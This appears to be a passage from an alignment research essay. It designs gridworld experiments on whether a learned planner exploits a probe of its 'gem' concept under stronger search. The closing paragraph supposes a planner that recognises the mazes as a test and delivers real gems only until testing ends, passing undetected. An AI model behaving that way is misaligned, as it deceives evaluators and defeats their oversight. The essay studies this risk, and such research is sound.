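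Running a thousand mazes at nine search strengths in four versions takes 36,000 episodes. That is manageable, since Sommer and Schilling ran 43,200 just to choose checkpoints for one setting. A thousand mazes with one agent show only how that agent behaves, so the experimenter should also train several agents from different random starting points, each with its own probe.

### Blaming the probe or the concept

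A fall in both probe versions would show that the probe is unsafe to optimize, but the network's concept might still be sound. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes of the Sokoban network gave weight both to channels that carried the plan and to channels that only correlated with it. A gem probe could have the same flaw, for instance by relying on a channel for blue objects.

The experimenter can use the gates to check. Suppose the planner fills its tray with teal hexagons. They can then have the world model predict what will happen if the agent puts a teal hexagon on a pedestal. If the model predicts that the gate will open, the network itself treats teal hexagons as gems. If it predicts that the gate will stay shut, the network distinguishes them from gems and the probe failed to detect the difference.

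That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it would only partly help retargeting. Engineers who want to aim a search at a concept need a method for reading it, and one that fails under search is no use to them even if the right information is elsewhere in the network.

### How far a pass extends

If the gem count never falls, the result applies to these mazes with up to 128 revisions. If the planner finds an exploit in 0.5% of mazes with 128 revisions, a test of 500 mazes would still have an 8% chance of finding none. If each further 128 revisions had the same independent chance of finding an exploit, the planner would find one in 39% of mazes by 12,800 revisions. Bakshi and Bose prove a related result about picking the top-scoring of N plans. If the scores are normally distributed and the scorer's errors have a fixed spread, the worst possible outcome gets worse without limit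 as N grows.

A more capable system would search harder, but it would probably also have a better concept of a gem. Whether it would be safer depends on which improves faster, and testing a single small agent can't show that. Experimenters could train agents of several sizes and measure how many times each one revises its plan before its gem count starts to fall. If the larger agents could make more revisions before the decline, and normally made far fewer than that, this would be better evidence than any single passed test, though it would still be an extrapolation from gridworlds.

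The outside program's results don't transfer directly to a learned planner either. The program can find arrangements that the planner would never try, since a learned planner tends to propose plans like those that worked in training. But learned habits can also make a search more efficient. RP1, for example, beat a hand-written search while using a thousandth as many predictions. A learned planner might therefore easily find an exploit that a hand-written search misses.

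The planner's training also matters. RP1's training rewarded predicted results, so a plan that exploited the world model counted as a success. A planner rewarded for real results would have been penalized for such plans and might learn to avoid them, though it might not avoid exploits that were impossible in its training mazes. Experimenters should train both kinds, because if only the planner rewarded for predicted results exploits its concept, search strength can't be the whole explanation.

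### Concepts without an agreed answer

Every object in the simulator either is or isn't a gem, because the programmer decided that blue hexagons are gems, but nobody can write such a rule for flourishing. People would agree about many ordinary lives, but they would disagree about a population kept permanently content by a drug, or people who exist only as computer simulations. If a planner steers toward such a future, there is no independent way to tell whether it is exploiting its concept of flourishing or has found an unfamiliar way to succeed.

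Strong search makes this worse if it favors unusual outcomes. An intermediate experiment could use a concept with disputed cases, such as a tidy room, and ask several people to judge the room that each plan produces. The experimenter would report the share of plans the judges disagree on and the success rate among the rest. If the disputed share rose from 5% to 60% as the search got stronger, a high success rate among the rest would mean little. The experiment could show that stronger search produces more disputed outcomes, but not how to handle them.

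### Planners that can reason about their own errors

The gridworld planner can't consider whether its gem probe might be wrong. A more capable planner might be able to, which could make it safer. Turner and Byrnes both expect an agent that cares about diamonds to reject a plan it knows would only fool its diamond concept. Such an agent might also collect evidence before acting on a doubtful case.

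The pedestals allow a small test of this, because an agent can try an unfamiliar object on one before carrying it to the tray. The trial takes time and doesn't raise the probe's reading of the tray, so a planner that only maximizes that reading has no reason to run one. A planner that treats its gem concept as fallible evidence about gems has a reason to check the object first, especially if it is a new shade of blue. The experimenter can count how often the agent runs such trials and whether it leaves an object behind when the gate stays shut.

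The same ability could also make a planner more dangerous. If the planner aims at a high reading, understanding its own concept would help it find the concept's errors directly, instead of by chance while searching thousands of plans. It might also recognize the mazes as a test and deliver real gems until the test was over. Such a planner would pass at every search strength the experimenter tried, and the experimenter could not tell it from one that aimed for real gems by counting the gems on the tray.
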